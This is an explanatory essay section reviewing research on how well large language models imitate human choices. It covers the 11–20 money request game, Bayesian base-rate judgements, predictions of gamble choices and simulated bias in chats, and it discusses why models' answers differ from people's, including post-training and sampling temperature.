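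Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed it to measure how many of these steps people take, and gave it to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv. If the other player asks for $x+1$ with probability $P(x+1)$, a request for $x$ earns on average

$$x + 20\,P(x+1)$$

The table shows the students' requests and what each request would have earned against them. It also shows the Nash equilibrium, the mix of requests at which nobody can gain by changing their own request. At equilibrium, every request from 15 to 20 earns an average of 20 shekels.

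| Request | Steps down from 20 | Equilibrium | Students | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

Most students took two or three steps and explained their choice that way. Many of those who asked for 16 or less said they had guessed.

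In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the game 1,000 times each. The last column below shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each model's requests and the students' (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap).

| | Average request | Standard deviation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 17.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 19.00 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
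| Claude 3 Opus | 19.01 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.99 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.51 | 2.57 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 asked for 19 every time. If it played against a copy of itself, each would earn 19, but both would earn 20 if they asked for 20. GPT-3.5's answers varied more than the students' answers, but the pattern of variation didn't match theirs.

Economics students aren't typical people. The researchers also recruited 143 Americans, who generally took fewer steps, so GPT-4's average may be less unusual than it looks. But the Americans' requests varied about as much as the students' did, and giving the models the Americans' demographic details, such as age, sex, income and religion, didn't make the models' requests more varied.

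The answers also depended on details that shouldn't matter. In Chinese, GPT-4 almost always asked for 20. Claude 3 Sonnet almost always asked for 20 in April 2024 and for 19 in October. Some of the models' explanations showed they had misunderstood the rules. For example, both Claude models sometimes claimed that asking for one shekel *more* than the other player earns the bonus.

Other researchers had found that LLMs reason at least as deeply as people in a similar but much more famous game, in which players guess two-thirds of the average guess. Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the rules of both games. The models got the famous game's rules right 75% to 100% of the time and the 11–20 game's rules almost never. They may therefore have resembled people in the earlier studies partly because they recalled the famous game.

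### Condemning a judgement one also makes

Models sometimes exaggerate human patterns. Suppose a ward has ten surgeons, eight of them men, and ten nurses, two of them men. If a man and a woman walk out in identical scrubs, Bayes' rule gives the man an 80% chance of being a surgeon and the woman a 20% chance. Someone who says so is reasoning correctly from the numbers, but may well come across as sexist. In 2019 Jack Cao and colleagues found that people condemn others for making such judgements but make them themselves.

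*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the same inconsistency in five experiments with more than 5,000 trials. The models did about as well as people on the reasoning task, though they followed rules more rigidly. They also condemned others who had used Bayes' rule, and did so more than people do. Cheung and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in moral dilemmas, where models showed a stronger omission bias than people.

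A model may learn to apply base rates in statistics exercises and to criticise their use in discussions of prejudice because these are different kinds of text, and next-token prediction doesn't require it to reconcile the two. Post-training against stereotypes could then strengthen the criticism. Both ideas are guesses, but they are simpler than "hypocrisy", which suggests a single mind that judges its own conduct by a lower standard.

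### Predicting ten thousand gambles

Knowing how people behave is a different skill, which Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They used 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles that at least 15 people had answered. They asked models to predict what a person would choose and, separately, to choose for themselves. The table shows how two models' predictions correlated with people's choices and with the option that had the higher expected value (average payoff).

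| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | 1 | 0.48 |

When the models reasoned first, they predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payoff. They were wrong about people, who often choose differently, though not necessarily irrationally.

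Reasoning improved the correlation with people's choices, but it also increased the average squared error for three of the four models tested with and without it, probably because the models gave the same answer every time when they reasoned. If 60% of people choose a gamble and a model predicts that everyone will, the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. An uninformed prediction of 50% would have a squared error of only 0.01.

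The models' own choices followed expected value almost as closely as their predictions did (0.90 for GPT-4o with reasoning). So, unlike the chess teacher, these models predicted that people would do roughly what the models would do themselves. Following expected value this closely seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-4, like people, prefers a sure gain but gambles to avoid a loss. The difference may be that those gambles are famous, while hardly anyone has written about most of the 9,831 used here.

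In a second, reverse test, the models saw what someone had chosen and had to infer what she liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated 0.97 with people's. Liu and colleagues explain that people also interpret one another's choices as if everyone were rational, even though they aren't rational themselves. The models had therefore learned what people *think* people are like, as we would expect from a system trained on text. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had actually chosen.

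### Playing the participant in a chat

A model may predict decisions better if it knows something about the person. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then make one of six decisions. Three decisions tested status quo bias, the tendency to stay where you are, and three tested framing. In one of the status quo decisions, the participant is an assistant professor at College A and has an offer from College B. In other versions, the jobs are reversed or the participant has neither.

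Before deciding, half the participants answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. The other half had to compare musicians whose fees and ratings the chatbot described only relative to one another, then remember the last musician's details. Each model then received a participant's demographic details and the conversation so far, and had to respond as that participant.

Six decisions and two kinds of conversation gave 12 cases in which people might show a bias, and they clearly did in six. With a neutral instruction, GPT-4.1 was right on nine of the 12 and its smaller version on ten. GPT-5 was right on only four, which may be because it reasons before it answers and GPT-4.1 doesn't. When the prompt told the models to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", GPT-5 rose to eight and GPT-4.1 fell to seven. A more capable model can therefore be a worse stand-in for people,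 although 12 cases are too few to rank models with confidence, and both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 have since been superseded.

GPT-4.1 never missed a bias, but it greatly exaggerated most of them. The study measures the size of an effect with Cohen's $h$, which compares the shares of people, $p_1$ and $p_2$, who pick an option in two versions of a question:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

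After the easy conversation, $h$ for the choice of college was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1. The effect for people is about as large as a rise from 50% to 72%, and the effect for GPT-4.1 is about as large as a rise from 1% to 99%.

GPT-4.1 also learned little about the individuals. Adding the conversation raised its accuracy from 62% to 76% on the investment decision and from 47% to 63% on one of the framing problems, but made little difference on the other four decisions. Accuracy hardly changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced what participants had said with random text, so the model was apparently responding to the chatbot's questions rather than the participants' answers.

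### The right order and the wrong size

Models have done better at forecasting the results of whole experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. Such an experiment might show each person one of several messages about vaccination, then ask whether they intend to get vaccinated. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of various Americans, then compared the average simulated answers across the messages to predict each message's effect.

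GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with 469 real effects. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters. Memorized results can't easily explain this, because many of the experiments hadn't been published when GPT-4's training data ended.

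However, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary. Correlation doesn't measure this exaggeration. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still a perfect 1. The error is harmless if a charity only wants to pick the better of two appeals, but it could lead the charity to mail an appeal that raises less than the postage. A researcher who knew the usual exaggeration could correct for it by halving the predictions, but the same correction may not work for other models or subjects.

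Too little variety among the simulated participants might cause some of this exaggeration. Suppose a message persuades one undecided person in five. If the simulated participants all resemble one typical undecided person, the message will tend to move either nearly all of them or nearly none. That would fit the huge effects in GPT-4.1's choices of college, but it would need to be tested by checking whether more varied simulations produce smaller effects.

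GPT-4's predictions were also somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others. Combining these predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. This supports using models to plan experiments, a much more modest use than replacing participants. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* similarly concludes that simulated participants sometimes approximate real ones but are unreliable.

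### Training a model on people's choices

If ordinary text teaches a model too little about how people behave, developers can add records of behaviour. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and others did this with Centaur, published in *Nature* in 2025. They collected transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice. They tested it on participants whose data they had held back, and on experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or a new subject. Centaur generally predicted people's choices better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks.

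The score in these tests was the average of

$$-\log P(c_t \mid \text{instructions},\, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

where $c_t$ is a participant's choice on trial $t$, so a lower score is better. The formula shows a weakness, because the model sees everything the participant chose earlier. Suppose someone is choosing between two slot machines and has picked the left one in nine of the last ten trials. "Left" is a good prediction for the next trial, and a program can make it without knowing what a slot machine is.

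In 2025 Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed Centaur's task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on some tasks, so good scores don't show that it understood the task as participants did. But it generally predicted best with the original instructions, so the instructions did affect its predictions.

A harder test is to let Centaur make all the choices. Binz and his co-authors did this for a few experiments and reported that its strategies varied much as people's do, which copying a participant's earlier choices can't explain. Gao and colleagues gave Centaur the 11–20 game, which was new to it as far as they knew, and concluded that it failed to behave like people. That is true but a little harsh, because the amounts it requested were varied and diverged less from the students' (0.29) than those of any of the eight ordinary models that saw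 only the rules.

Gao and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on the students' 108 choices, with reasons reconstructed from the original article. The model's divergence from the students' choices fell to 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. But they tested the model against the same choices they had trained it on, so this shows only that it can copy a distribution.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, offer better evidence that such training generalises. They used 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. In experiments left out of the training, their best model matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better than it did before fine-tuning. This is the right measure for simulating a crowd, because a model can't do well on it by giving everyone the average answer.

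### Why models and people come apart

**People write about choices more often than they record them.** They write down advice about money, arguments for being fair and explanations of famous experiments, but rarely which of two gambles they picked. Liu and colleagues add that editors remove mistakes from books and articles before models learn from them. This reporting bias fits their finding that models match people's beliefs about how others behave better than they predict what people do. Models also predict choices better after training on recorded ones, which fits this explanation, although such training would probably help whatever the cause of the problem.

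But missing records can't be the whole explanation, because the same models, with the same training text, predicted highly rational choices only when they reasoned first. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, its predictions correlated less with expected value than people's choices did.

**Models don't have human limits of memory and time.** An LLM can look back at every word of its prompt, so it can easily recall the last musician's fee. The difficult conversation strengthened two of the framing effects in people. One grew from 0.23 to 0.57 in people but fell from 2.22 to 1.98 in GPT-4.1. The other grew in both. Across all six decisions, the changes in GPT-4.1's biases most closely resembled the changes in people's when it was prompted to be biased ($\rho$ = 0.77), but with six data points this could be chance.

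Models still differ from people when they have no time to think. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes weighed the probabilities properly and sometimes ignored them, treating a 1% chance like a 99% chance. People don't usually ignore probabilities, although they do distort them. In the 11–20 game, GPT-4 took fewer steps of reasoning than the students did. We would expect the opposite if the main difference were that people run out of memory. To imitate people, a model would need the same limits that people have.

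**Post-training narrows the answers.** If post-training selects one of the many characters a base model can imitate, the model's answers should vary less, because one character tends to give one answer. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Robert Kirk and others, which found that training on human feedback significantly reduces the variety of a model's output. Gao and colleagues also note that Claude 3 Opus sometimes justified asking for 20 shekels as fair, which sounds more like an assistant's reason than a player's. Models' tendency to answer "no" to moral questions, which people don't share, also appears to come from post-training.

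The way the software draws tokens is another possible cause. If a network gives an answer the probability $p_i$, a temperature of $T$ changes this to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The 11–20 experiments used $T$ = 0.5, which turns a 70–30 split into 84–16 and would make any model look more uniform than it is. But Gao and colleagues got roughly the same results at a temperature of 1, which leaves the networks' probabilities unchanged, so the uniformity came mostly from those probabilities.

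Post-training doesn't always make a model's answers less varied than people's, since GPT-3.5 had also been trained on human feedback and its requests varied more than the students'. The best test would be to run the 11–20 game on a base model and on copies saved at each stage of its post-training. If the base model's requests were spread between 17 and 19 and later copies' requests were all the same number, post-training would be the cause. If the base model's requests were all 19, the uniformity would have come from pretraining, and choosing a different character afterwards might not restore the variety.
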